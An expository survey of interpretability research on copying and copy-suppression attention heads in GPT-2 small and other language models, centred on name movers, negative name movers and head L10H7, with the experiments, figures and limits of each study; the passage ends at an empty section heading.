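Wang and colleagues measured copying only for names. They were studying how GPT-2 small completes a sentence that mentions Mary and John and then has John give a drink to someone, where the right continuation is "Mary". To test whether certain heads copy names in general, they took the residual stream at each name's position after the first MLP and multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, which simulates full attention to that name. They then applied the final layer normalisation and the unembedding to get logits. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name was among the five highest logits.

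For suppression, they repeated the calculation with the sign of the OV matrix reversed. Apart from the effect of bias terms, this reverses the order of the logits, so the negative copy score is the share of names whose logits are among the five lowest under the original matrix. The heads they identified as copying names had copy scores above 95%, and the two heads that lower the correct name's logit had negative copy scores of 98%.

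An average head scored just under 20% on the positive version and 12% on the negative one. Both averages are far above chance, since five tokens chosen at random from the vocabulary would include the right name about once in 10,000 tries. Some heads outside the two groups must therefore copy or suppress names at least some of the time. With averages this high, a score of 15% is not by itself a sign of specialisation.

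The copy score is correctly low for a head like the one in the two-token example. A head that always promotes the same five names would pass only when the sampled name was one of those five, which is 5% of the time with 100 equally common names. But the score covers only names, so a head could copy every name, suppress every verb, and still score 100%. Like other rank measures, it also doesn't show how much a name's logit changes.

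### Why GPT-2 small needs an effective embedding

Wang and colleagues took their input from after the first MLP, while the OV table of a one-layer model starts from the embedding matrix $W_E$. The difference matters in GPT-2 small because it uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

When the embedding and unembedding matrices are tied, the direct path from the current token to the logits is $W_E^\top W_E$. This matrix is symmetric, so it scores "Obama" after "Barack" as highly as "Barack" after "Obama", though only the first is common in English. Its diagonal holds the squared length of each token's embedding, which favours repeating the current token. A useful prediction requires some other component to change the token's representation.

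In GPT-2 small, the first MLP seems to do much of this. McDougall and colleagues cite earlier studies in which later components relied more on this MLP's output than on the raw embedding. They also describe a direct test that removes the raw embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP has added its output. The model's average loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044 on 3,000 documents, so the later layers don't need the raw embedding.

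An OV table built from $W_E$ would therefore describe the response of a late head to vectors that later layers hardly use. A strong copier could look weak in such a table, or a weak one strong, because the head learned to read a different representation. McDougall and colleagues instead use what they call the effective embedding, which is the first MLP's output for a single token with attention switched off, so that no other token can influence it. The OV table becomes

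$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

The MLP is non-linear, but it produces one fixed vector per token, so the table still has one column for each token and the measures above still apply. Wang and colleagues take their input from real sentences, so it also contains the position vector, the raw embedding and whatever the first layer's heads added from other words.

The effective embedding only approximates what a late head reads. McDougall and colleagues tested it on the key side of L10H7, using tokens that the head attends to strongly. When they kept only the part of the key input that lies along the effective embedding, attention to these tokens fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. The median fall was smaller, at 0.06, when they instead used the residual stream just before the head from a run where each token could attend only to itself and to the marker at the start of the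 text. They measured attention, so the results don't give the size of the error in an OV table, but the OV circuit reads from the same residual stream.

### Copying gender, number and related words

All of these measures test whether a token affects its own logit, but some heads copy a property of a word instead of the word itself. In models slightly larger than their toy ones, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that carry a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. They considered this a meaningful kind of copying, and cited it as one reason they couldn't settle on a definition of copying.

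A small table with invented numbers shows how the measures come apart on such a head:

| | Attending to "he" | "him" | "she" | "her" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "he" | 1 | 2 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| "him" | 2 | 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| "she" | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| "her" | −1.5 | −1.5 | 2 | 1 |

Every diagonal entry is positive, but none is the highest in its column, so no token counts as copied under the strictest rank test. If the test accepts the top two entries in each column, all four tokens pass. The eigenvalues are 6, 0, −1 and −1, which gives a score of 0.5. Unlike the score, the eigenvectors show what the head copies. The one with the largest eigenvalue sets "he" and "him" against "she" and "her".

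Suppression also extends to related words. McDougall and colleagues looked at cases in real text where L10H7 attended strongly to a token. In 42% of them, that token was among the ten most suppressed but wasn't the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a close relative: the same word with different capitalisation or spacing, its singular or plural, another word with the same root, or a fragment from a different tokenisation, such as "keley" and " Berkeley". A test that checked only the most suppressed token would have counted all of these cases as failures.

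Related words tend to have similar vectors, so a head that suppresses one might also suppress the others as a side effect. McDougall and colleagues think this explains only part of the pattern, because the average cosine similarity between the attended token and its most suppressed relative was 0.52, where 1 would mean identical directions. They suspect that the head suppresses a whole family of related words. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* similarly distinguishes induction heads that copy one token at a time from others that copy on a semantic level.

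### What a copying score leaves open

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) used a copying score while studying a temporary failure in Pythia, a family of models released with checkpoints from throughout training. Early in training, these models complete the sentence about Mary and John with the repeated name, John, more often than with the correct name, Mary. In the 160-million-parameter model, accuracy on this choice drops to 32% before recovering.

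At that low point, they ranked heads by how strongly each wrote the repeated name. They then checked whether the top five heads attended to that name and whether their OV circuits mapped a name to its own output direction. Four of the five passed in the 160M model, including L5H9, which had an output score of 0.674. All five passed in each of two larger models.

Dahiya and Blondin didn't treat this as proof that copying caused the mistake, because a head's weights may map names to themselves while the head affects the prediction through something else it reads at the same position. They had seen a similar gap elsewhere in the same model, where a direction in the residual stream clearly encoded whether a name had been repeated, but removing it made the predictions worse.

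Their causal test used a separate set of 21 heads in the 160M model, selected because replacing the output of any one of them improved the prediction. They replaced these heads' value vectors at the first mention of the repeated name with vectors from a prompt that had a different name there, and changed nothing else directly. The logit of the original name fell by about 2.0 and that of the substituted name rose by about 2.3. The replacement would have made little difference if the heads only raised the logit of whichever name was repeated, so together they carry the identity of the name they read.

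The test covers all 21 heads together, and Dahiya and Blondin allow that individual heads may have different roles. L5H9 is one of the 21, so its score of 0.674 is consistent with the result of the swap, but neither measures how much of the mistake is due to L5H9's copying. With further training, the same 21 heads, which had worked against the correct name, eventually helped the model choose it.

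## Heads that attend to the same word and push it in opposite directions

A copy score describes what a head would write if it gave a name all its attention. It doesn't show whether a head that copies names and a head that suppresses them ever attend to the same name in the same sentence. Checking that requires running the model on text and looking at both the attention and the output.

### The indirect object task and path patching

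Wang and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small, using prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Mary is the indirect object and John, whose name appears twice, is the subject, so the sentence should continue with "Mary". They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject.

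Over 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, which makes the indirect object about 35 times as likely as the subject. The model ranked the indirect object above the subject in 99.3% of cases. The average probability of the indirect object was only 49%, presumably because these sentences can also continue with words that aren't names, such as "the".

A head can affect this difference by writing to the logits directly or by changing what later heads do. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to isolate the direct effects. They paired each sentence with another from the same template that had three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to". They recorded one head's output at the last word of this second sentence. Then they ran the model on the original sentence and replaced the head's output with the recorded one, but only along paths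 that reach the logits without passing through another head.

The second sentence has the same grammar but no repeated name, so the swap removes the head's information about which name is right. The logit difference then falls if the head had been raising "Mary" relative to "John", and rises if the head had been lowering it.

Leaving out the paths through other heads also prevents those heads from compensating. GPT-2 small contains backup heads that copy the right name only when the usual name-copying heads are missing. In an ordinary ablation, these backup heads could hide part of the effect of removing the usual ones.

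Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large effect. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 sharply reduced the logit difference, and Wang and colleagues called these heads name movers. Patching L10H7 or L11H10 sharply increased it, and they called these two heads negative name movers.

### Name movers and negative name movers

At the last word of the sentence, the name movers place an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. Earlier heads, called S-inhibition heads, keep the name movers from attending to the subject. In 500 samples, the more a name mover attended to a name, the more it wrote along that name's unembedding vector, with a correlation above 0.81.

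Some correlation follows from the formula for a head's contribution, which multiplies the attention weight by the OV term. A correlation this strong also requires the OV term to be similar for most names. If the term were positive for some names and negative for others, the same attention weight would produce very different outputs.

Wang and colleagues report that the negative name movers share all the properties of the name movers, except that they write in the opposite direction. The copy scores fit this. The name movers scored above 95% on copying names, while the negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, have negative copy scores of 98%. So both groups attend to the indirect object, and their OV circuits account for their opposite effects on its logit.

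The heads' agreement about which word to attend to was measured in only one kind of sentence. The example about Mary and John has 14 tokens, so the causal mask leaves 105 weights in each head's attention pattern, but the comparison covers only the weights from the last token to the names. Every sentence also comes from the same 15 templates. Two heads could attend to the same name in all of these sentences and still attend to different words in a recipe or a news report.

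The name movers L9H6 and L9H9 write before layer 10 begins, so L10H7 reads a stream that already contains their output. L10H7 attends to words that earlier layers already predict, so it may be attending to "Mary" partly because these two heads have raised the logit for that name. L10H0 can't contribute to this, since it is in the same layer as L10H7.

In 2022, nobody had a tested explanation for why a model would learn to work against its correct answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads help the model hedge. Models are trained to reduce cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the token that actually came next, so a confident mistake adds a lot to the loss. Suppose the name movers alone would give a name 99% in sentences where it is right 90% of the time, with the remaining 1% on a single alternative. The average loss would be about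 0.47. Lowering the name's probability to 90% and raising the alternative's to 10% would reduce the loss to about 0.33, even though the model would be less confident when the name was right.

But training could also have reduced the model's confidence by weakening the name movers. The hedging account explains why less confidence might help, but not why it should come from separate heads. *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a post about McDougall and colleagues' work on L10H7, acknowledges that they still weren't sure why models devote single heads to suppression.

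### Induction heads and their opposites

In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head attends from the second "cat" to "sat" and raises the logit of "sat". It relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "sat" also carries information about "cat". The induction head's QK circuit matches this information with the second "cat", and its OV circuit copies "sat".

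*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that would come next if the sequence continued as before (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit. The tokens are random so that the model can't predict them from phrases it learned in training.

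Olsson and colleagues mention heads with the opposite effect only briefly, in a list of unexplained observations near the end of the paper. Their two largest full-scale models, with 24 layers (2.7 billion parameters) and 40 layers (13 billion), have a few heads that score well on prefix matching but negatively on copying. Olsson and colleagues ask what one could learn from these "anti-copying prefix-search" heads.

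Later work calls them anti-induction heads. *All's Fair in Love and Love* illustrates them with a text that contains "Barack Obama" and later repeats "Barack". Like an induction head, an anti-induction head attends to "Obama", but it lowers that word's logit. McDougall and colleagues found a general anti-induction effect in L10H7 of GPT-2 small, which has just 12 layers, so these heads aren't limited to very deep models.

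Olsson and colleagues also observed a case where such a head could be useful. They tracked a model's predictions for the opening of a Harry Potter novel during training. While induction heads were forming, the model got much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs". A head that lowered the logit of the expected continuation would have reduced this mistake, but it would also have made the next "Mrs Dursley" harder to predict.

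Here the attention patterns match on more than one row. The test measures whether a head attends to the expected next token throughout a repeated sequence, while the comparison of name movers covers only the last word of a sentence. But in repeated random text, too, different rules choose the same token. An induction head attends to "Obama" because "Barack" came before it. A head that attends to whatever the model is about to repeat would also choose "Obama", because the induction heads have already made it likely.

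The two rules give different results for "All's fair in love and". The word "and" hasn't occurred before, so an induction head has no earlier match to follow. L10H7 still attends to "love", because the model is about to repeat it. So an anti-induction head with a high prefix-matching score may not have the same QK circuit as an induction head, and the two may attend differently in ordinary prose.

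### When the text contradicts a known fact

A prompt can also make copying conflict with a fact the model learned in training. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can continue with "Google", which appears in the prompt, or with "Apple", which is true. They tested 10,000 such prompts on GPT-2 small and another 10,000 on Pythia-6.9B. GPT-2 small ranked the false word above the true one in 96% of its prompts.

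In GPT-2 small, L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10 strongly raised the logit of the false word relative to the true one, while L10H7 and L11H10 strongly lowered it. So the three name movers and the two negative name movers have the same opposing roles in a task about companies, languages and places.

At the last token, all these heads attend mainly to the false word, which surprised Ortu and colleagues. They found that the two heads favouring the true answer, "Apple", lower the logit of the false word, "Google", rather than raising the logit of "Apple". These heads contribute −1.13 and −1.05 to the logit of "Google", the lowest values of any heads in the model, and their contributions to the logit of "Apple" are below the average for their layers. Removing both heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

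#### Increasing attention to the false word

Ortu and colleagues then multiplied the attention weight from the last token to the false word in each of the two heads. They did this after the softmax, so all other weights stayed the same. Multiplying by 5 increased the share of true answers from 4% to 50%, although this changed only two of the 33,264 attention weights GPT-2 small computes for such a prompt. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%.

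The result follows because a head's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by its OV term. The OV term for the false word is negative, so five times the attention subtracts five times as much from that word's logit. If the −1.13 and −1.05 come entirely from attention to the false word, the change lowers its logit by about another 8.7, ignoring later components and the final normalisation. In a name mover, the same change would make the false word more likely.

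Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small with a wider range of multipliers:

| Multiplier | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers in 10,000 prompts | 65 | 412 | 1,377 | 5,032 | 5,274 | 70 |

With a multiplier of 0, the two heads no longer read the false word but otherwise work normally. The share of true answers is then 0.65%, the same as when Ortu and colleagues removed the heads, so almost everything these heads contribute to true answers on these prompts must come from reading the false word. With a multiplier of 100, the model mostly produces neither the true word nor the false one.

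When Campregher and colleagues instead altered randomly chosen heads in the same layers, using multipliers up to 10, the model mostly kept repeating the false word. The larger multipliers can push an attention weight above 1, which a softmax can't produce. The experiment therefore shows the direction in which the OV circuits act on the false word, but not how a head behaves in normal use.

#### False words or any repeated word?

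These results fit two accounts of the suppressing heads. The heads might lower the logits of words that conflict with facts the model has learned, or of any word the model is about to copy. Campregher and colleagues tested this by putting the true word into the first sentence of the prompt, "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, extra attention to "Apple" should do little harm.

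True answers became steadily rarer as the multiplier grew. In GPT-2 small they fell below 90% at a multiplier of 5 and below 70% at 10. In Pythia-6.9B they also fell below 70% at 10, and the wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also". Very large multipliers disrupt the model anyway, but the decline began below 5. Campregher and colleagues concluded that the heads suppress copying in general, and that they favour the truth in the original experiment only because the word they suppress there is false.

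In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the true word is part of the subject, as in a question about who makes the Honda Aviator. With a multiplier of 10, GPT-2 small gave the true answer in 71% of these prompts but in only 23% of the others. In 45% of the others, it gave neither the true word nor the false one. Many of the true answers the model gave in place of the false one may therefore also have been copies, taken from the product's name instead of the false sentence.

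Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found the same weakness by sorting the prompts by topic. Cars and computers accounted for over half of them, and product names in these categories usually begin with the company's name. Multiplying the attention by 5 made true answers outnumber false ones only in these two categories and in one on internet and telecoms. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only prompts for which GPT-2 small's top prediction was the true word when the false sentence was absent, but Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues found that only 5,179 of the 10,000 original prompts met this condition. After they corrected the selection, the intervention still raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46% among prompts where the model gave one of the two words.

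In another experiment, Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" Before the intervention, the model gave 2,158 true answers and 2,171 false ones. Afterward, it gave 2,751 true and 175 false. The heads eliminated 1,996 false answers, but the number of true ones rose by only 593. In the remaining 1,403 prompts, the model gave some other word, as we would expect if the heads suppress a word without supplying a replacement.

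Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, instead call these heads "copy regulators", which penalise copying a false word and reward copying a true one. This conflicts with the experiment in which extra attention to "Apple" made "Apple" less likely. The disagreement may arise because Wiegman and colleagues also used a measure that passes the logits through a softmax. Lowering the logit of "Google" then raises the probability of "Apple", even if the head writes nothing about Apple. The evidence from the swapped prompts is more direct and favours general copy suppression. The three reproductions share an author, Maria Heuss, so they aren't fully independent.

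As in the sentences about Mary and John, the heads attend mainly to the same word at the last token. The evidence for such opposing heads is weaker in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Dotsinski and colleagues found one head, L27H20, that strongly promoted the false word, while support for the true word was spread over several heads. Switching off L27H20, or multiplying by 5 the attention of the two heads that most favoured the true word, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. They couldn't tell whether Llama's heads are less specialised or the logit lens had failed to find the right ones.

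### Two heads trained only on the indirect object task

GPT-2 small learned to predict all kinds of text, so its heads may have many functions besides completing sentences about Mary and John. Adhikari trained small attention-only models only on the symbolic version of the task, in which a marker after the names shows where to predict the name that occurred only once. With six names, there are 60 possible inputs.

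A model with one layer and one head fails. Its OV circuit raises the logit of whatever name it reads, but the head attends almost equally to both names and gives each about 50%. With a second head, the model solves the task perfectly. The output of the first head, L0H0, points mostly along the sum of the two names' directions, and the output of L0H1 points mostly along the correct name's direction minus the incorrect one's. If $c$ and $n$ stand for these two directions, and the outputs are of equal size, then

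$$(c + n) + (c - n) = 2c$$

so the incorrect name cancels. The two heads push the incorrect name in opposite directions, but both raise the correct one.

At the marker, L0H0 attends to the first two names, while L0H1 attends to the repetition and to the name that occurred only once. When Adhikari gave all the names the same averaged embedding, so that only their positions could distinguish them, L0H0's pattern stayed the same, which means it selects its sources by position. L0H1 now attended mostly to the position of the repetition, so its attention to the unrepeated name depends on the names' identities.

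But L0H1 can't select the single name in the way its averaged pattern suggests, because each score in a one-layer model depends only on the destination and one source. If the names are John and then Mary, their scores at the marker are the same whichever name is repeated. The repetition can take attention away from both earlier names, but it can't change the ratio of attention between them. The attention to the single name must therefore be a tendency across many pairs of names.

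The eigenvalues of the QK circuits also differ. Each head has a width of 4, so its table has at most four non-zero eigenvalues. L0H0 has one of about −5.2 and a complex pair of about 2.3 ± 1.6i. These nearly cancel when added, so the head's score is −0.06 on the scale from −1 to 1. L0H1 has a much more negative eigenvalue, about −17.5, and a score of −0.65. Adhikari interprets this as strong suppression of attention to certain tokens.

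However, these spectra reveal little about the attention that matters for the task. They describe the scores among all eight tokens, but the model predicts from the marker, which is only one row of the table. They also leave out position, which determines where L0H0 attends. The OV spectra, which indicate copying in L0H0 and a mixture of copying and subtraction in L0H1, match the heads' outputs better.

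L0H0 and L0H1 push the incorrect name in opposite directions, but they read it mostly at different positions, and they push the correct name in the same direction. They are therefore not a small version of a name mover and a negative name mover. Adhikari obtained two heads with similar attention patterns by training the same model without position embeddings. Both attended mainly to the correct name, but accuracy fell to about 70%, and the heads did not divide clearly into one that adds and one that subtracts, as they did in the model with position embeddings.

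## Copy suppression in GPT-2 small, head L10H7

L10H7 lowers the logits of the correct name in sentences about Mary and John, the false company in sentences about the iPhone, and the expected continuation in repeated random text. McDougall and colleagues proposed that a single rule, copy suppression, explains all three results. They tested it on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's web-page training data.

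### Three steps

The prompt "All's fair in love and" illustrates the three steps of copy suppression. First, components in earlier layers raise the logit of "love" at the position of "and", even though the word has only just occurred. Second, L10H7 attends from "and" back to "love" because the model is about to predict it. Third, the head's OV circuit lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

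Ordinary text contains many such cases. In a passage about millions of Adobe users who picked easy-to-guess passwords, the early layers predict a second "Adobe" in place of "passwords", and L10H7 lowers its logit. In another passage, they predict a second "cocaine" after "cocaine and", but the next word is "alcohol".

To see how common the pattern is, McDougall and colleagues took the 5% of predictions on which L10H7 had the greatest effect, which account for half of its total reduction in loss. They sampled from the cases where removing the head made the prediction worse, and counted a case as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

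- Just before L10H7, the logit lens showed a token from the text among the ten most likely continuations.
- That token was one of the two to which L10H7 attended most.
- It was also among the ten tokens whose logits L10H7 lowered most.

About 80% of the sampled cases qualified. The sample favours cases where the head is most useful, so it can't show what L10H7 does in the rest of the text.

Most of the head's influence is direct. Replacing its direct effect with an average raised the model's loss by about 0.010, from roughly 3.03, while averaging its effects through all later components raised it by 0.0016. The researchers could therefore concentrate on what L10H7 writes to the logits and largely ignore how later layers use its output.

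### Which tokens L10H7 suppresses

The head's OV table uses effective embeddings, the representations of single tokens after the first MLP. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, a token's own logit is among the ten that fall most when the head attends to it. For 98.86%, it is among the 5% that fall most, a much looser standard of about 2,500 tokens.

These figures are calculated as if the head gave one source all its attention and the source position held information about only one token. Neither is true in real text, so McDougall and colleagues also collected pairs of source and destination tokens from OpenWebText where the attention weight was above 10%. In 78.24% of them, the source token was among the ten most suppressed tokens. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, since the first counts every token in the vocabulary once and the second counts a token each time the head attends to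 it. Still, the weights predict the head's behaviour on real text fairly well.

Results from other methods support this description. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) classifies heads from their weights alone, and labels both L10H7 and L11H10 as suppressing names and the three name movers as copying them. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* uses sparse autoencoders, networks that split a layer's output into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some of these features lower the logit of a token that appeared earlier in the text.

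L10H7 often lowers the logit of a token closely related to the one it attends to, even more than that of the attended token itself. For example, one passage mentions "SteamVR" and later "Valve's alternate reality", where the model wrongly predicts " VR" after "alternate". The head attends to the earlier "VR", which has no space before it, and most strongly lowers the logit of " VR" with a leading space, which is a different token. McDougall and colleagues call this semantic copy suppression. They say it may have developed after the head formed and may be unrelated to why the head formed.

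### Which token the head attends to

The second step requires L10H7 to attend to whatever the model is about to predict. To test this on the weights, McDougall and colleagues built a QK table with a different kind of input on each side. The query comes from a token's unembedding vector $u_w$, which stands for "the model is about to predict $w$". The key comes from a token's effective embedding $e_t$, which stands for "the token at this position is $t$". Each entry in the table is then

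$$u_w^\top\, W_{QK}\, e_t$$

If the head attends to predicted tokens, the largest entry in the row for "love" should be in the column for "love". For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the largest entry was in the token's own column.

But GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a simpler head might pass this test too. A duplicate token head, for instance, matches similar vectors on the query and key sides, so from "and" it would attend to an earlier "and" rather than to "love".

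To rule out the possibility that L10H7 mainly attends to copies of the current token, the researchers repeated the test with queries built from effective embeddings, which represent the current token, instead of the unembedding, which represents the predicted token. The median rank of a token's own key went from 1 to about 78. In L3H0, a duplicate token head, the pattern was reversed, with a median rank of 2 for queries from the effective embedding and about 1,900 for queries from the unembedding. Rank 78 is still in the top 0.2% of the vocabulary, so L10H7 has some preference for copies of the current token, but it responds much more strongly to the predicted one.

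By contrast, the best median rank for any name mover was 561, across every combination of query and key inputs that the researchers tried. So L9H9 and L10H7 both attend to "Mary" at the end of the sentence about Mary and John, but their QK circuits select that token by different rules.

The selections agree because L10H7 depends on the name movers. McDougall and colleagues replaced the name-mover output that the two negative heads received with name-mover output from sentences containing three unrelated names. The extra attention the negative heads gave the indirect object over the first mention of the subject then nearly disappeared, falling to 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10. The name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads to avoid attending to John, while the negative heads mostly attend to whichever name the name movers copy.

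### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

These tests show that L10H7 can suppress copying, but not how much of its behavior is copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues therefore used a method they called copy suppression-preserving ablation. They removed everything from the head except the mechanism they had described, and measured how much of the head's effect remained.

The ablation restricts the head's output, a weighted sum of one vector per source token, in two ways:

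1. The OV restriction projects each source's vector onto that token's own unembedding vector and keeps the result only if it is negative. A vector with 768 entries is thereby reduced to a single number, the amount by which the head pushes against the token it has read.
2. The QK restriction keeps only the 5% of source tokens that the logit lens ranks as most likely to come next, and replaces the vectors from all other sources with averages.

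At the end of "All's fair in love and", the head can therefore still lower the logit for "love", but it can no longer separately raise the logit for "war" or bring in information from "fair".

The researchers compared the model's predictions before and after each change using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $P(w)$ is the original probability of token $w$ and $Q(w)$ the probability after the change, the divergence is

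$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \ln \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

It is zero if the predictions are identical. They averaged it over OpenWebText, once for the restricted head and once for a mean ablation of the head's whole direct effect, and defined

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar D_{\text{restricted}}}{\bar D_{\text{removed}}}$$

For example, if removing the head changes the predictions by an average of 0.010 and restricting it to copy suppression changes them by 0.002, copy suppression explains 80% of the head's effect.

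| Restriction | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| QK only | 95.2% |
| OV only | 81.1% |
| Both | 76.9% |

With both restrictions, the share rose to 88.1% for the 1% of predictions on which removing the head changed the output most.

The OV restriction causes most of the loss, probably in part because it discards much of the suppression of related words. Suppose the head attends to " prisons" but its output points directly opposite the unembedding vector for " prison". Suppose also that the two tokens' unembedding vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.52, the average that McDougall and colleagues found for such pairs. Projecting the output onto the vector for " prisons" and then measuring its effect on " prison" multiplies that effect by 0.52 twice, leaving about 27% of it.

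The QK restriction is the milder one because it keeps the head's original attention weights and only restricts which sources count, based on how strongly the model predicts them. A score of 95.2% therefore shows that nearly all of the head's effect comes from attending to likely next words, but it doesn't show how the head selects them.

### Objections to the 76.9%

McDougall and colleagues claim that copy suppression makes up at least 76.9% of L10H7's role across the training text, but their appendices contain several reasons to be careful with that number.

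L10H7 scored highest on this method among the heads in layers 9 to 11, but many heads that aren't negative heads still scored above 50%. A score of 50% is therefore weak evidence that a head suppresses copying, and comparing L10H7's 76.9% with these other heads' scores is more informative than comparing it with zero.

The choice of KL divergence also matters, because this measure gives little weight to unlikely tokens. Suppose a head raises a token's probability from 0.01% to 0.1%. If that token comes next, the head reduces the loss by 2.3, a large improvement, but the KL divergence between the two predictions is only about 0.0014. The ablation is likely to miss such cases, since it keeps only the suppression of tokens to which the model already assigns high probability.

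Copy suppression explains 82% of L10H7's effect when measured by the net change in loss, but only 45% when measured by the absolute change on each prediction, which keeps gains and losses from canceling out. It therefore reproduces the head's average benefit much better than its effect on individual predictions, partly because L10H7 makes almost as many predictions worse as it makes better. Most heads in the last three layers, not just negative heads, have harmful direct effects on more than a quarter of predictions.

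#### Rebuilding the attention pattern

McDougall and colleagues also ran a stricter test that altered only the QK circuit. If L10H7 finds its target through the unembedding vector of the predicted word, that vector should be enough to reconstruct the attention pattern. They recomputed the attention score for each source token using only the part of the destination's residual stream that lies along that token's unembedding vector. This recovered just 25% of the head's effect.

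The reconstruction often failed when L10H7 attended to a proper noun or a related form of the predicted word, so the researchers used the directions of all related words together and fitted a scale and a constant for every token in the vocabulary. This raised the share to 61% on text they had not used for fitting. But because it has two fitted numbers for each of 50,257 tokens, the improved version partly describes the head's observed behavior as well as testing the proposed mechanism.

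The head still seemed to be doing copy suppression where the reconstruction's errors were largest. Of 6,000 predictions, 57 had a KL divergence of at least 0.1 from the original model, and in 39 of these the strongest attention went to a capitalised word. This suggests that the reconstruction misses some predicted names, not that the head is doing something unrelated.

L10H7 must therefore also read something perpendicular to the unembedding vector. In the sentences about Mary and John, the researchers split the head's preference for the indirect object into contributions from different parts of its input. The largest came from L9H6 and L9H9, as expected, but for both heads, the part of the output perpendicular to the unembedding vector for "Mary" mattered slightly more than the parallel part. Adding more of the parallel part alone increased attention to "Mary", so the unembedding vector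 has a causal role too.

The study did not establish what the perpendicular part represents. Across ordinary text, it tends to matter for the same predictions as the parallel part, which is evidence against it having a separate purpose. So "attends to the word the model is about to predict" describes L10H7's behaviour well, although its QK circuit uses more than the vector that represents the prediction in the logits.

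### Self-repair and backup heads

Copy suppression also helps explain an earlier puzzle. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the three name movers in GPT-2 small, the model's preference for the correct name fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. L10H7, which normally reduces this preference, even began to increase it slightly. Wang and colleagues could not explain why or how this happened.

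Researchers call such compensation self-repair, but it doesn't require any component to detect damage. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the logit of "Mary" and the negative heads respond by subtracting 1, for a net effect of 2. Removing the name movers takes away the 3, but it also leaves the negative heads without a strong prediction of "Mary" to suppress, so they stop subtracting 1. The logit therefore falls by 2 instead of 3.

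To measure each component's share, McDougall and colleagues compared its contribution to the logit difference before the name movers were knocked out, $x_c$, with its contribution afterwards, $y_c$. They divided its change by the total change across all later components:

$$\text{share}_c = \frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

Backup heads, which take over the copying when the name movers are missing, accounted for much of the rest. Compared with the negative heads, they respond in the opposite way in both circuits:

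| | When name movers copy a name | Effect of attending to the name |
|---|---|---|
| Negative heads | attend to it more | lower its logit |
| Backup heads | attend to it less | raise its logit |

Removing the name movers reverses the entries in the middle column. The negative heads then attend less to "Mary" and subtract less, while the backup heads attend more to it and add more. Both changes favour the right answer, so we can't tell from compensation alone whether a head's OV circuit copies or suppresses.

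The weights support this account. Combining the name movers' OV matrices with the QK matrices of later heads shows how copying a name would affect attention to it. Among 141 names, the copied name had a median rank of 1 in both negative heads. In the backup heads L10H2, L10H6, L10H10 and L11H2, its median rank was between 114 and 141, near or at the bottom. But the backup heads don't seem to depend on the name's unembedding vector. Removing that direction from the signals they received changed most of their contributions very little.

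The two negative heads also compensate for each other. L10H7 weakens the prediction of a word before it reaches L11H10, so L11H10 suppresses the word more when L10H7 is removed. This connection accounts for up to half of L10H7's small indirect effect on the loss.

The 39% applies to one task in one model. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024), who had both worked on the L10H7 study, looked for self-repair in ordinary text and in several model families. They measured it by replacing a head's output with its output on unrelated text, then subtracting the change in the head's direct effect from the change in the correct token's logit. For instance, if a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing that lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

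Many late heads showed some self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of it to the final layer normalisation. Removing a head often reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the normalisation scales up everything that remains, including other components' support for the same token. This can produce self-repair even when no later head or MLP changes its output. A small set of MLP neurons also contributed, so copy suppression is only one of several causes.

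### Confidence and calibration

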